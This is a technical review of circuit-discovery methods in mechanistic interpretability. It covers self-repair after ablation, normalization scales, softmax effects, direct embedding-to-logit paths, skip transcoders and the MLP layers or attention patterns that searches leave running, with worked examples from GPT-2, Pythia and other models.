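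The average also depends on a limit: Rushing and Nanda restricted each token's percentage to between 0 and 100% before averaging, because the single-token values were so extreme. They note that one could almost interpret the result as the scale offsetting more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

Much of the remaining compensation comes from components that behave differently after the ablation. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of what earlier heads write. When a head is ablated, these neurons cancel less, which makes up for some of the loss. The neurons involved differ from prompt to prompt. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

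*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) separates real backup heads from the effect of the scale. It ablates the name-mover heads and looks for other heads whose contribution grows. It scores this search by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Freezing the scale raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The growth of the known backup heads fell from 0.076 to 0.062, which is 81% of the original, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had inflated the contributions of all the heads, which made the backups harder to pick out, but it did not account for most of the backups' growth.

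Rushing and Nanda do not think self-repair invalidates circuit discovery. A circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and importance is so unevenly distributed that a component may rank near the top even if its importance is badly underestimated. They are more concerned about borderline components, because the amount of self-repair varies between heads.

This argument is about ablating one component at a time, where rescaling makes the ablated component look less important than it is. In a pruning search that removes thousands of nodes together, rescaling also strengthens the few that remain, and both effects favour small circuits.

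### Softmax hides importance in a similar way

Attention's softmax also divides by a total, which depends on every attention score. The resulting weights must add up to 1, so lowering one score raises the other weights. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this effect attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

Their example has three token positions with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If a researcher ablates the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. A researcher who ablated only one score at a time would therefore conclude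 that neither matters.

Gradients run into the same difficulty. Let a_j be the score of position j, s_j its weight, and g_j the gradient of the model's output z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

summed over all other positions k. If the positions that receive most of the attention are equally useful, the differences g_j − g_k between them are zero. The remaining positions have tiny weights, so they add almost nothing. The gradient for the score nearly vanishes even though the information at these positions may decide the answer.

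Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in real language models, examining the 1% of attention weights with the most influence on the output. They found cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose, but in these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately.

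To fix this, Edin and colleagues compute the gradient with a flatter softmax. If three weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, doubling the softmax temperature raises the last one to 0.066. The gradient then reflects what would happen if attention moved to a position with different information. The change applies only to the gradient calculation, so the model's output stays the same. They also treat the normalization scale as a constant in this calculation, as Arora and colleagues did when ranking neurons.

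Their full method averaged 2.13 on one of the two measures in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task. Circuits score higher on that measure when they outperform the full model. On the other measure, which counts distance from the full model in either direction, the method did about as well as an existing one. So the evidence that it finds circuits closer to the original computation is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

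Edin and colleagues tested how much freezing the scale, or treating it as constant, helps on a problem that takes less compute: ranking the input words by importance. Freezing usually gave better rankings, but not in every model. One measure was how much the model's prediction suffers when the top-ranked words are removed. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this fell from 0.69 to 0.36 in Llama 3.2 1B without freezing. In Qwen 2.5 3B, however, it was as high or higher without freezing on all six datasets, although a second measure got worse on five of them.

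### Language models without LayerNorm

One way to avoid the problems normalization causes is to study models without it. Training a large language model without normalization is difficult, so Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from trained models. Stefan Heimersheim, a member of the team, had already done this for GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. The 2025 paper extends this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters.

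The method replaces the changing scale σ with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. The layer then becomes a linear operation that one can merge into the neighbouring weights. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so Baroni and colleagues proceeded gradually:

1. They fixed the scale in front of the first MLP layer, trained the model until its loss had settled, and went on to the next MLP layer.
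2. They did the same for the inputs to the attention heads, treating the path to queries and keys separately from the path to values.
3. They fixed the final scale, in front of the output matrix.

An extra penalty during training kept the stream's scale more similar across token positions. Without it, the procedure worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models. The process used 0.3% to 1% of the original amount of training data, according to the forum summary *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

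To separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from the effect of further training, Baroni and colleagues also trained a control model with LayerNorm for the same number of steps. The table gives each version's loss on a filtered collection of varied text.

| Model | Training steps | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
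| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removal raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.06 compared with the control, and longer training did not close the gap. The filter matters for GPT-2 XL because it excludes texts with control characters and other tokens that never occurred in the data used for removal. On the unfiltered collection, the average loss was 130.2 after removal, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few texts on which the model was confidently wrong account for nearly all of the difference in the averages.

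The preprint concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, has a more cautious title and concludes only that these models can perform comparably without it. The narrower claim fits the evidence better because the weights could adapt to its removal, as they could in the networks trained without biases.

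Later work extends the approach to other designs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalization layers from a GPT-2-scale model that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give positions a weight of exactly zero. The loss rose by 0.0087. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) removes normalization during training, using a normalization layer that gradually becomes a linear map.

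### What models without LayerNorm show about attribution

With these models, Baroni and colleagues could measure how much freezing distorts direct logit attribution, a popular way of estimating a component's direct effect on the output. This method divides the component's output by the stored scale from the original run and multiplies the result by the output matrix. The alternative is to subtract the component from the final stream, recompute the scale and measure the change in the logits.

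In GPT-2 small, the two calculations differed by 49% of the average size of the effect, averaged over all attention heads. The difference was 58% in the control model and necessarily zero in the model without LayerNorm, which has no scale to recompute. In the original model, rescaling is therefore about half as large as the typical effect researchers are trying to measure, even when only one head is missing.

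Baroni and colleagues count the difference as an error of the frozen calculation, but it is an error only if the calculation is meant to predict what happens when a component is removed. In the example of the ten nodes, suppose one component supplies 60 of the unrelated activity, at right angles to the remaining 80, so that the total length is √(60² + 80²) = 100. Frozen attribution gives this component an effect of zero, which is correct as a measure of what it writes towards the answer. Removing the component and recomputing the scale, however, raises the normalized signal from 0.10 to 10/√(10² + 80²) = 0.12.

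Some neurons appear to work entirely through the scale. These confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer, write in directions that have little effect on how the logits rank. They increase the norm of the residual stream and therefore the final scale, which brings all logits closer together and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues identified three in GPT-2 medium. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, and its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original model.

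Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, another fast method. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation, without rerunning the model for each one. Many researchers had blamed normalization for the method's errors, but on 480 indirect-object prompts, the errors in GPT-2 small were about the same with and without LayerNorm.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a possible explanation: most of the error comes from how the whole network after the component responds to the change. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were nearly uncorrelated, so the curvature of a single operation is almost useless for predicting the error. Removing one nonlinear operation leaves the softmax and the MLP neurons, which can produce plenty of curvature on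 their own.

### Whether to freeze, remove or keep normalization

The case for freezing is that a circuit should not get credit for amplification that the original model never applied. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing and avoiding zero ablation as ways to keep ablated models closer to normal. Freezing needs no new model and directly prevents the kind of gain seen in the two-node example.

However, the clamp's stored scales come from a run of the full model, so at every layer and token position the circuit receives a number that depends on the prompt and on components that the researcher has supposedly ablated. Zhang therefore writes that circuits found with the clamp "are not standalone subnetworks". For example, if a researcher ablates confidence neurons but keeps the original scales, the neurons' effect on the output remains, so no search will need to include them. A fixed average scale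 would carry no information about the prompt, but the experience with GPT-2 shows that a model cannot switch to such averages everywhere without further training.

Removing normalization avoids both amplification and frozen scales, but it produces a different model. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues suggest caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals. Running the same pruning search on both versions would be useful. If circuits in the model without LayerNorm were about as large as those in the original with frozen scales, the extra nodes would be less likely to be a side effect of freezing.

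A commenter under the post on weight-sparse circuits prefers to leave normalization active and let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. In the example, the adversary could leave the unrelated activity of length 100 in place. The two-node circuit's signal would then be 2/√(2² + 100²) = 0.02, the same as with a frozen scale, but the model would compute the scale itself.

Researchers who keep the usual procedure can at least record the ratio S/S′ of the original scale to the scale in the circuit run at each normalization step. A ratio near 1 means that freezing the scale would change little. In the two-node example the ratio is 18.7, which would be a clear reason to repeat the search with the original scale before reporting a circuit size.

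## Embeddings, output matrices and direct paths through the residual stream

When a researcher ablates every attention head and MLP layer, the current token's embedding still travels along the residual stream to the last normalization step, which rescales it, and then to the output matrix, which turns it into logits. Methods that ablate only heads, neurons or MLP layers cannot remove this path, and on some tasks it alone can produce the right answer.

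### The direct path

Elhage and colleagues explain the route with a transformer that has no layers at all. It embeds a token and immediately converts the result into logits:

logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a vector with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else, W_E is the embedding matrix, and W_U is the output matrix. The product of the two matrices is a table with a score for every pair of current and next token. The model gets no information from earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows another.

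Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the embeddings are (3, 0) for "Barack" and (0, 2) for "the". The output matrix takes the logit of "Obama" from the first dimension and the logit of "house" from the second. After "Barack", the logits are 3 and 0, so between these two words the model gives "Obama" a probability of 95%. After "the", the logits are 0 and 2, so it gives "house" 88%. Earlier words don't affect these logits.

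The same product W_U W_E appears in the equations of every larger transformer, where it describes the direct path from the embedding to the output. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, the logits are the direct path's contribution plus one contribution from each head. The other parts of a larger model also predict some of the pair frequencies, so the direct path does not match those frequencies exactly. Elhage and colleagues find that the direct path often accounts for pairs that general grammar cannot explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

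They also describe a way to measure it in attention-only models. They run the model once to record its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns fixed and every head's output set to zero, and record the loss. This second run leaves only the direct path, so its loss is that of the empty circuit under zero ablation. Each further run replaces every head's output with the output that head computed in the previous run, which adds paths through one more head.

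In models with MLP layers and normalization, three details change what the direct path can do.

When all layers are ablated, the final normalization step usually amplifies the embedding. The empty circuit therefore shows what the direct path can contribute when a circuit is run, but overstates what it contributes in the intact model.

Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both embedding and output. The direct path's score for "Obama" after "Barack" is then the dot product of the two embeddings, which is also its score for "Barack" after "Obama", apart from scaling. The path therefore cannot learn that one order is common and the other rare. It also tends to favour repeating the current token, because a vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with others. Gao and colleagues use separate matrices, so their direct path can learn which order is more common.

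GPT-2 adds a position embedding to the residual stream, so its direct path can favour different next tokens at different positions. In Elhage and colleagues' models, position affects only queries and keys and never enters the stream. Gao and colleagues trained most of their models without position embeddings and found that this made little difference to the loss.

### The bigram table

Gao and colleagues gave their weight-sparse transformers a second route from the current token to the logits, the table of token pairs mentioned earlier. This dense matrix has one row and one column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 4.2 million entries.

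The bigram table stores token-pair frequencies that would otherwise take up what Gao and colleagues call valuable space in the sparse MLP and attention layers. They report that models with the table have better loss than models without it. They also argue that dense parts are acceptable if they are very simple to interpret, and each entry in this table is a prior log probability for one token pair.

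This is a reasonable defence of the individual entries, but it is less clear whether anyone understands the whole table. Elhage and colleagues discuss the same problem for one-layer attention-only models, which one can also rewrite as tables of token scores. They say that no algorithmic mystery remains in such a model, but that it contains far too much for anyone to keep in their head. The table's size matters less for explaining a single task, which needs only a few entries.

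For most of the 20 tasks, the table cannot choose the answer. The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers, and in most pairs the last token appears to be the same in both prompts. The table then adds the same logit difference d to both. If it were the only thing affecting the choice, the average loss over the pair would be

½ [ ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ln(1 + e^d) ]

This loss is smallest at d = 0, where it equals ln 2, about 0.69. The target loss was 0.15, so the circuit has to get its information from earlier tokens. The same argument applies to the direct path. The examples below follow Gao and colleagues' task descriptions.

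| The model chooses between | What decides the answer | Can the last token decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A closing single or double quotation mark | The opening mark | No |
| ".add" and "+=" after a variable name | Whether the variable began as a set or a string | No |
| ":" and "(" after a function's name | "lambda" or "def" just before the name | No |
| ":" and a new line after "True" | "while" or "return" just before "True" | No |
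| ":" and something else after "else" or "elif" | The keyword itself | Yes, if the prompt ends with the keyword |

The third and fourth tasks need information from just one token further back, but a table of pairs cannot use it. In the last task, Python code nearly always has a colon directly after "else" and never directly after "elif", so the table could probably do the task alone, which an empty circuit would confirm.

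The table can still make a circuit smaller on tasks where it can't choose the answer. If the task loss covers the whole vocabulary, it has two parts:

−ln P(right) = −ln P(either answer) − ln P(right, given either answer)

If the table raises the combined probability of the two answers from 60% to 95%, the first part of the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.05. The circuit can then meet the 0.15 target with a logit difference of about 2.3 between the two answers. Without the table, it would need extra nodes to rule out the other 2,046 tokens.

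### Reads, writes and the stream itself

The masks that Gao and colleagues use apply where a block reads from the stream and where it writes to it. Suppose that one channel of the stream receives 3 from the embedding and 2 from the first layer, and that the second layer reads it. Leaving normalization aside, a researcher can intervene in three ways:

- Ablating the first layer's write replaces the 2 with that write's average, say 0.5. Every later reader now finds 3.5 in the channel.
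- Ablating the second layer's read gives that layer an average value, but the output matrix and all other layers still read 5.
- Ablating the stream itself after the first layer replaces the whole 5 with an average, and everything that reads the channel later receives this average.

Gao and colleagues use the first two but not the third. In a separate experiment, they edited a sparse model's activations. The edits would naturally have gone in the residual stream, but they made them at the next reads from it because stream locations "are not 'nodes' in our framework". They also put no mask between the stream and the output matrix. If a search removed every node, each block would write only constants, and the embedding would still reach the output.

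Masking the stream would close this route, but it removes the contributions of all earlier components to a channel at once, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. In the bracket-counting circuit, for example, two attention layers write to the same channel, and masks on the writes can separate their contributions.

Skipping a whole layer leaves the stream running in the same way. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, define skipping layer l as setting

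h(l+1) = h(l) instead of h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where h is the stream and f the layer's computation. They tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 layers with ordinary attention and 18 with a faster alternative called linear attention. Skipping the 6 attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Skipping the 18 others raised it to 268,337, which is as bad as choosing uniformly among that many tokens. So although the embedding passes a skipped layer unchanged, the remaining layers could make little use of it.

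Borobia and colleagues skipped six randomly chosen layers in each of five trials. Perplexity was 204,370 in the one trial that skipped the first layer and averaged 350 in the other four. The later layers probably depend on what the first layer does with the raw embedding, although a single trial is weak evidence for this.

Which components keep running after an ablation also depends on the model's architecture. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each block has an attention path and a second path side by side. Borobia and colleagues zeroed the attention paths' outputs, which left the second path and the MLP running in every block, and perplexity rose only from 5.6 to 17.7. In Qwen, skipping a layer also removes its MLP, so the larger damage there does not show that Qwen relies more on attention. Borobia and colleagues warn against this comparison for the same reason.

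### Input and output nodes in edge-based graphs

Methods that ablate edges can cut the direct path because they usually treat the embeddings as a node. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses a typical graph, with the embeddings as the input node, the logits as the output node, and the heads and MLP layers in between. In this graph, the direct path is a single edge from the embeddings to the logits.

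Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known search over such a graph, ACDC. It works backwards from the output:

1. Take the output node and test its incoming edges one at a time, replacing what each edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
2. Remove the edge for good if this moves the output probabilities away from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold.
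3. Repeat for each earlier node until the search reaches the input.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) learn all the edge masks together by gradient descent. They mix original and corrupted outputs with Hanna and colleagues' formula, but let the masks take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. The embedding has a separate mask for every reader, including the output. To allow this, the model keeps a list of all earlier outputs instead of adding them up. Each component can then read a different mixture, and no shared stream bypasses the masks. The list takes extra memory, and the largest experiment, on the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, used 32 H100 GPUs per run.

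Cutting an edge removes only what differs between the original and corrupted prompts. In the indirect-object task, Conmy and colleagues corrupt a prompt about John and Mary by replacing the names with three others. Both versions end in "to", so the embedding at the last position is the same in both. Cutting the edge from input to output therefore changes nothing at that position, and ACDC will always remove the edge if the output is measured only there. The finished circuit doesn't contain the edge, but the embedding of "to" still reaches the output matrix and can make names more likely in general.

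Position embeddings cause the same problem throughout the graph, because two prompts of equal length have identical ones. In the compiled Tracr models, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed every component that depends only on position. They had to randomize the position embeddings in the corrupted prompts to recover these components, as with the input edge in X-Proportion. The usual corrupted prompts for language models leave position unchanged, so the resulting circuits rely on positional information but omit the components that carry only that information.

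A search may also return edges with no connection to the input. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applied Edge Pruning with a target of removing 98% of edges, and notes that this target does not force a complete path from the start of the stream to its end. The replacement values determine whether disconnected edges affect the output. With values from a corrupted prompt, a node cut off from the input computes exactly what it computed on that prompt, so its outgoing edges carry the same values whether or not they are in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues deleted such edges from their indirect-object circuit for this reason. With zero ablation, a disconnected node can still write a constant from its biases, so deleting its edges could change the result.

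Edge-based methods sometimes allow only certain edges to be removed. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, prunes only edges that move information between token positions, because this movement is the subject of the study. All connections within a position stay on, including the direct path and every MLP layer at the last token, so the always-on part can compute much more from the last token than token-pair frequencies.

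The output matrix itself is never ablated in these graphs. A search can cut edges into the output node, but the full matrix always converts whatever arrives there into logits.

### Skip transcoders

Some replacement models add a new direct path of their own. In transcoders, the sparsely active units that stand in for an MLP layer are called latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced a variant, the skip transcoder, with a linear path from input to output beside the latents. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used one for the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M:

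f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest latents, here 32, and sets the others to zero. This limit does not apply to W_skip, which is a dense matrix.

The extra path is useful because, near any given input, a transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to changes in at most 32 directions, whereas a real MLP layer may respond to many more. Google DeepMind also trained skip transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, and the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that MLP layers may behave partly like linear maps, which the skip path can capture explicitly. In the experiments in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, skip transcoders gave a better trade-off between interpretability and loss.

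The figure of 32 active latents doesn't count the skip path. The residual stream in Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so 32 latents use 32 × 2 × 768 = 49,152 weights to read and write. W_skip has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, all used at every token, which is 12 times as many as the active latents use. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* reports that the skip path doesn't lower interpretability scores, but those scores rate explanations of the latents, not of the skip path. The paper leaves a deeper analysis of the skip path to future work.

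This matters for circuits if a search can ablate the latents but not the skip path. With all latents and attention heads ablated, and normalization left aside, a skip transcoder in one layer adds

W_U W_skip W_E t

to the logits, which is another table of token pairs. If the heads are on, the skip path also transforms whatever they have moved from other positions. It cannot compute anything nonlinear, such as whether exactly one of two features is present, but it can turn information into a form that a later layer reads.

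A researcher can avoid the problem by making the skip path a node and replacing W_skip x with its average or with its value on another prompt. Setting all the latents to their averages while leaving the skip path on would show how much of the layer's computation the skip path does alone. DeepMind's release includes transcoders with and without the skip path, so a researcher could also run the same search on both and compare the circuits.

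### Tasks that the last token or its position can solve

Subject-verb agreement is among the easiest tasks for a direct path to solve when the subject comes right before the verb. After "The parents", the last token is plural, and a direct path that encodes token-pair frequencies will favour "have" over "has". It will also favour "have" after "The secretaries near the cars", but only because "cars" is also plural. Changing the ending to "near the car" makes the direct path favour the wrong verb, which distinguishes it from a mechanism that finds the subject.

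Position can reveal the answer when prompts come from templates. If every prompt with the answer "she" is one token longer than those with the answer "he", a model with position embeddings in its residual stream could distinguish the two groups using only the position of the last token.

A direct path can also score well on a task whose metric rewards a fixed answer. In the Greater-Than task, the model continues sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and should choose a number above 43. A common score is the total probability of all higher two-digit numbers minus that of all lower ones. The last token is "17" whatever the final two digits of the starting year, so a direct path that favours high numbers after a century could score well without any information about those digits. Bhaskar and colleagues note that always predicting 99 would do very well on this score, so they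 added a second score that counts only the ten numbers on either side of the starting year. Always predicting 99 scores zero on it unless the starting year ends in 89 or more.

Contrasting prompt pairs guard against all of these if the two prompts have opposite answers, the same last token and the same length. The direct path then gives both prompts the same logits in the empty circuit, so its accuracy over the pair cannot exceed 50%. Greater-Than doesn't fit this pattern exactly, because 99 is a correct answer for nearly every starting year, but one can compare how the probabilities shift between two years.

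When the prompts must end in different tokens, as in "The parent" and "The parents", the empty circuit shows how much the direct path contributes. Zero or mean ablation of all heads and MLP layers leaves the embedding as the only input-dependent signal, so any preference for the right verb that changes with the prompt must come from the embedding.

This test fails for methods that also replace the embedding, because their empty circuit reproduces the run on the corrupted prompt. For these methods, a researcher can instead keep only the edge from input to output. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −4 in the empty circuit and −3 with only this edge restored. The direct path then recovers 1 of the 8 units between the empty circuit and the full model, or 12.5%, without any contribution from heads or MLP layers.

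## MLP layers, attention patterns and error terms left running

The direct path uses only the current token, so it can contribute little on tasks that depend on earlier words. Larger parts of a model can contribute much more when a method leaves them running. Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit with every MLP layer left running. Some newer methods hold all attention patterns at their original values, and methods built on learned features usually keep an error term for whatever the features don't capture.

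### The MLP layers behind the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues report that their circuit contains 1.1% of the model's pairs of an attention head and a token position, a figure that excludes the MLP layers. They focused on heads because the task requires moving information between token positions, and only heads do that.

The MLP layers also affected which heads they chose. To find the heads that influence the output directly, they used a technique called path patching:

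1. They ran the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, and stored the activations.
2. They replaced one head's output with its value from the second prompt and held all other heads at their original outputs.
3. They recomputed the later MLP layers and measured how much the logit difference changed.

A head's "direct" effect therefore includes whatever later MLP layers do with its output.

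An appendix to "Interpretability in the Wild" reports the effect of mean-ablating the MLP layers. Ablating the first layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, so on average the model gave the wrong name a higher logit. Ablating any other single layer had little effect, but ablating all eleven later layers together reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. That run kept all 144 heads and the first MLP layer, yet it would score −1.1 / 3.56 = −31% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit's score of 87% therefore depends on MLP layers that are not part of its description.

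This leaves open whether the MLP layers choose between the names or only put the residual stream into a form that later heads can use. Wang and colleagues leave the question to future work. One could approach it by adding the twelve MLP layers to the ablation set, at separate token positions, and searching for the smallest combination of heads and MLP layers that still performs the task.

The first MLP layer may act partly as an extension of the embedding. To check that their name-mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues used the residual stream at a name's position after this layer, rather than the name's raw embedding. They passed it through each head's value and output weights and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, provided that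 the first MLP layer has already processed them.

Wang and colleagues describe their paper as "focusing our investigation on understanding the attention heads", a reasonable way to narrow the question. Their definition of completeness is broader and requires the circuit to contain "all the nodes used to perform the task". The completeness tests removed only heads, so the tests could not have detected a missing MLP layer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their discussion, where they list the effect of MLP layers and layer norms among the things they do not understand.

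Later work has sometimes dropped the qualification. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports circuits that perfectly replicate the original model's behaviour with fewer nodes than earlier methods needed. According to a footnote, "nodes" in its experiments are attention heads, or the output of a head at one position. The result shows how few heads are enough when the MLP layers are left running, but it does not measure how much of the whole model the task needs.

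The exclusion can also carry over into benchmarks. The same paper compares its method with ACDC, which scores connections between heads and MLP layers, by how well each recovers the attention heads in the hand-made circuits. Its own method reaches an average AUC of 97%. Such a comparison doesn't measure whether a method finds the right MLP layers.

### What MLP layers do when researchers include them

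Circuits for other tasks suggest that MLP layers can do much of the computation. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, predicts a verb after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like". They found two pathways. In one, features of the embeddings and MLP layers detect whether the subject is singular or plural and then promote matching verbs in general. The other starts in the same way, but attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause. A circuit made only of attention heads would include this transfer but leave out the detection step before it.

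Arithmetic is a clearer case. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The features that mattered for the answer formed parallel pathways, one for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size.

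Attention heads can bring both numbers to the equals sign, but they cannot easily finish the sum there. Suppose a neuron or feature receives u(x) + v(y) + c, where x and y are the two numbers and c is a constant, and is active when this total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

[u(1) + v(4) + c] + [u(2) + v(3) + c] > 0

The same terms also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must be positive too. So no single feature of this kind can respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and only those pairs, and the model needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues found features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Later features combine these entries into the sum.

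One test of the account reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. The new digit is what 9 + 9 would give, but the corresponding test on the other number produced 91, where the same logic predicts 92. These results are stronger evidence for separate pathways than for an exact rule for the digits.

If a researcher ablated only attention heads when studying this task, the heads that bring the two numbers together could look like the whole explanation, even though the lookup and the combination would both happen in components that were left running.

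### Keeping some heads and ablating the others

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, provide controls that help show what a heads-only faithfulness score can mean. They wanted to adapt Llama 3.2 1B to classify sentiment in Indonesian local languages with few training examples, while changing as little of the model as possible. They first searched for the heads that matter most for the task in Indonesian, keeping about 63 of 512 on average, and then trained only those heads and the LayerNorm parameters. Restricting the search to heads suits this purpose, because the search is meant to choose which heads to train.

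They tested the selected heads in two ways, first by mean-ablating all the other heads and then by ablating only the selected ones. As controls, they ran both tests on an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit and on the heads they ranked lowest. The table gives results for Indonesian and for Buginese, one of the local languages, as percentages of the full model's accuracy.

| Heads | Indonesian: accuracy left when only these heads are on | Indonesian: accuracy lost when these heads are off | Buginese: accuracy left when only these heads are on | Buginese: accuracy lost when these heads are off |
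|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered circuit | 81% | 53% | 103% | 17% |
| Random heads outside it | 43% | 14% | 88% | 2% |
| Lowest-ranked heads | 39% | 4% | 82% | −3% |

In Buginese, random heads had a faithfulness of 88%, although ablating them reduced accuracy by only 2%. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that such scores arise because the model spreads the task over redundant or self-repairing components. Guessing may also contribute, since the score does not subtract the model's accuracy with all heads ablated. Suppose a task has three equally common answers and the full model is right half the time. A model that always gives the same answer is right a third of the time, so its score is 67%.

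Testing the empty circuit, in which every head's output is replaced by its average, would help to separate these explanations. If all prompts end in the same token and the averages are the same for every prompt, the empty circuit must give the same answer every time. Any accuracy above what that constant answer achieves must come from the selected heads together with the MLP layers that process their output.

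Nur'aini and colleagues repeated both tests with zero ablation and found that faithfulness varied more. They warn that a set of heads can score highly on faithfulness under zero ablation even when removing them does little damage, so they treat the damage as the better guide. On that measure, the discovered circuit still did better on average.

The accuracy lost when heads are ablated is also an imperfect guide to their role. In the 3B version of the model, mean-ablating the lowest-ranked heads reduced accuracy in Indonesian by 31%, compared with 4% for random heads. These heads ranked last because their scores indicated that they worked against the right answer. The loss might reflect general disruption or a fault in the ranking, so it doesn't show that the heads support the right answer.

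### Attention patterns held at their original values

In the experiments above, the MLP layers respond to the ablation. Ameisen and colleagues exclude attention patterns in a stricter way, by recording them in the original run and then treating them as constants. Their method produces an attribution graph, which describes how the model reached its output on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a feature s to a feature t has the weight

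A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The weights of all edges into t add up to its total input before the activation function. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to the next, it contributes 1 to that total.

This addition is exact only if everything between two features is linear, so Ameisen and colleagues replace the nonlinear MLP layers with transcoder features and freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales. They say that the graphs account for which information moves between positions, "but not why the model moved that information". Their perturbation experiments keep the attention patterns fixed too, so they cannot reveal what the graphs leave out about attention.

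The indirect-object circuit shows how holding attention patterns fixed can hide the heads that shape them. Its name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. Four other heads, called S-inhibition heads, change the name movers' queries by writing to the residual stream, so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues ablated these four heads, the circuit's logit difference fell from 3.10 to 0.24. If the name movers' attention were held at its original values, they would keep copying the correct name, and most of this drop would probably disappear. The explanation would then include the few heads that copy the name but omit the steps that select it.

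Wang and colleagues also replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from prompts in which the two people had swapped roles. The logit difference changed from 3.55 to −3.16, so changing where the name movers attend was enough to reverse it almost completely.

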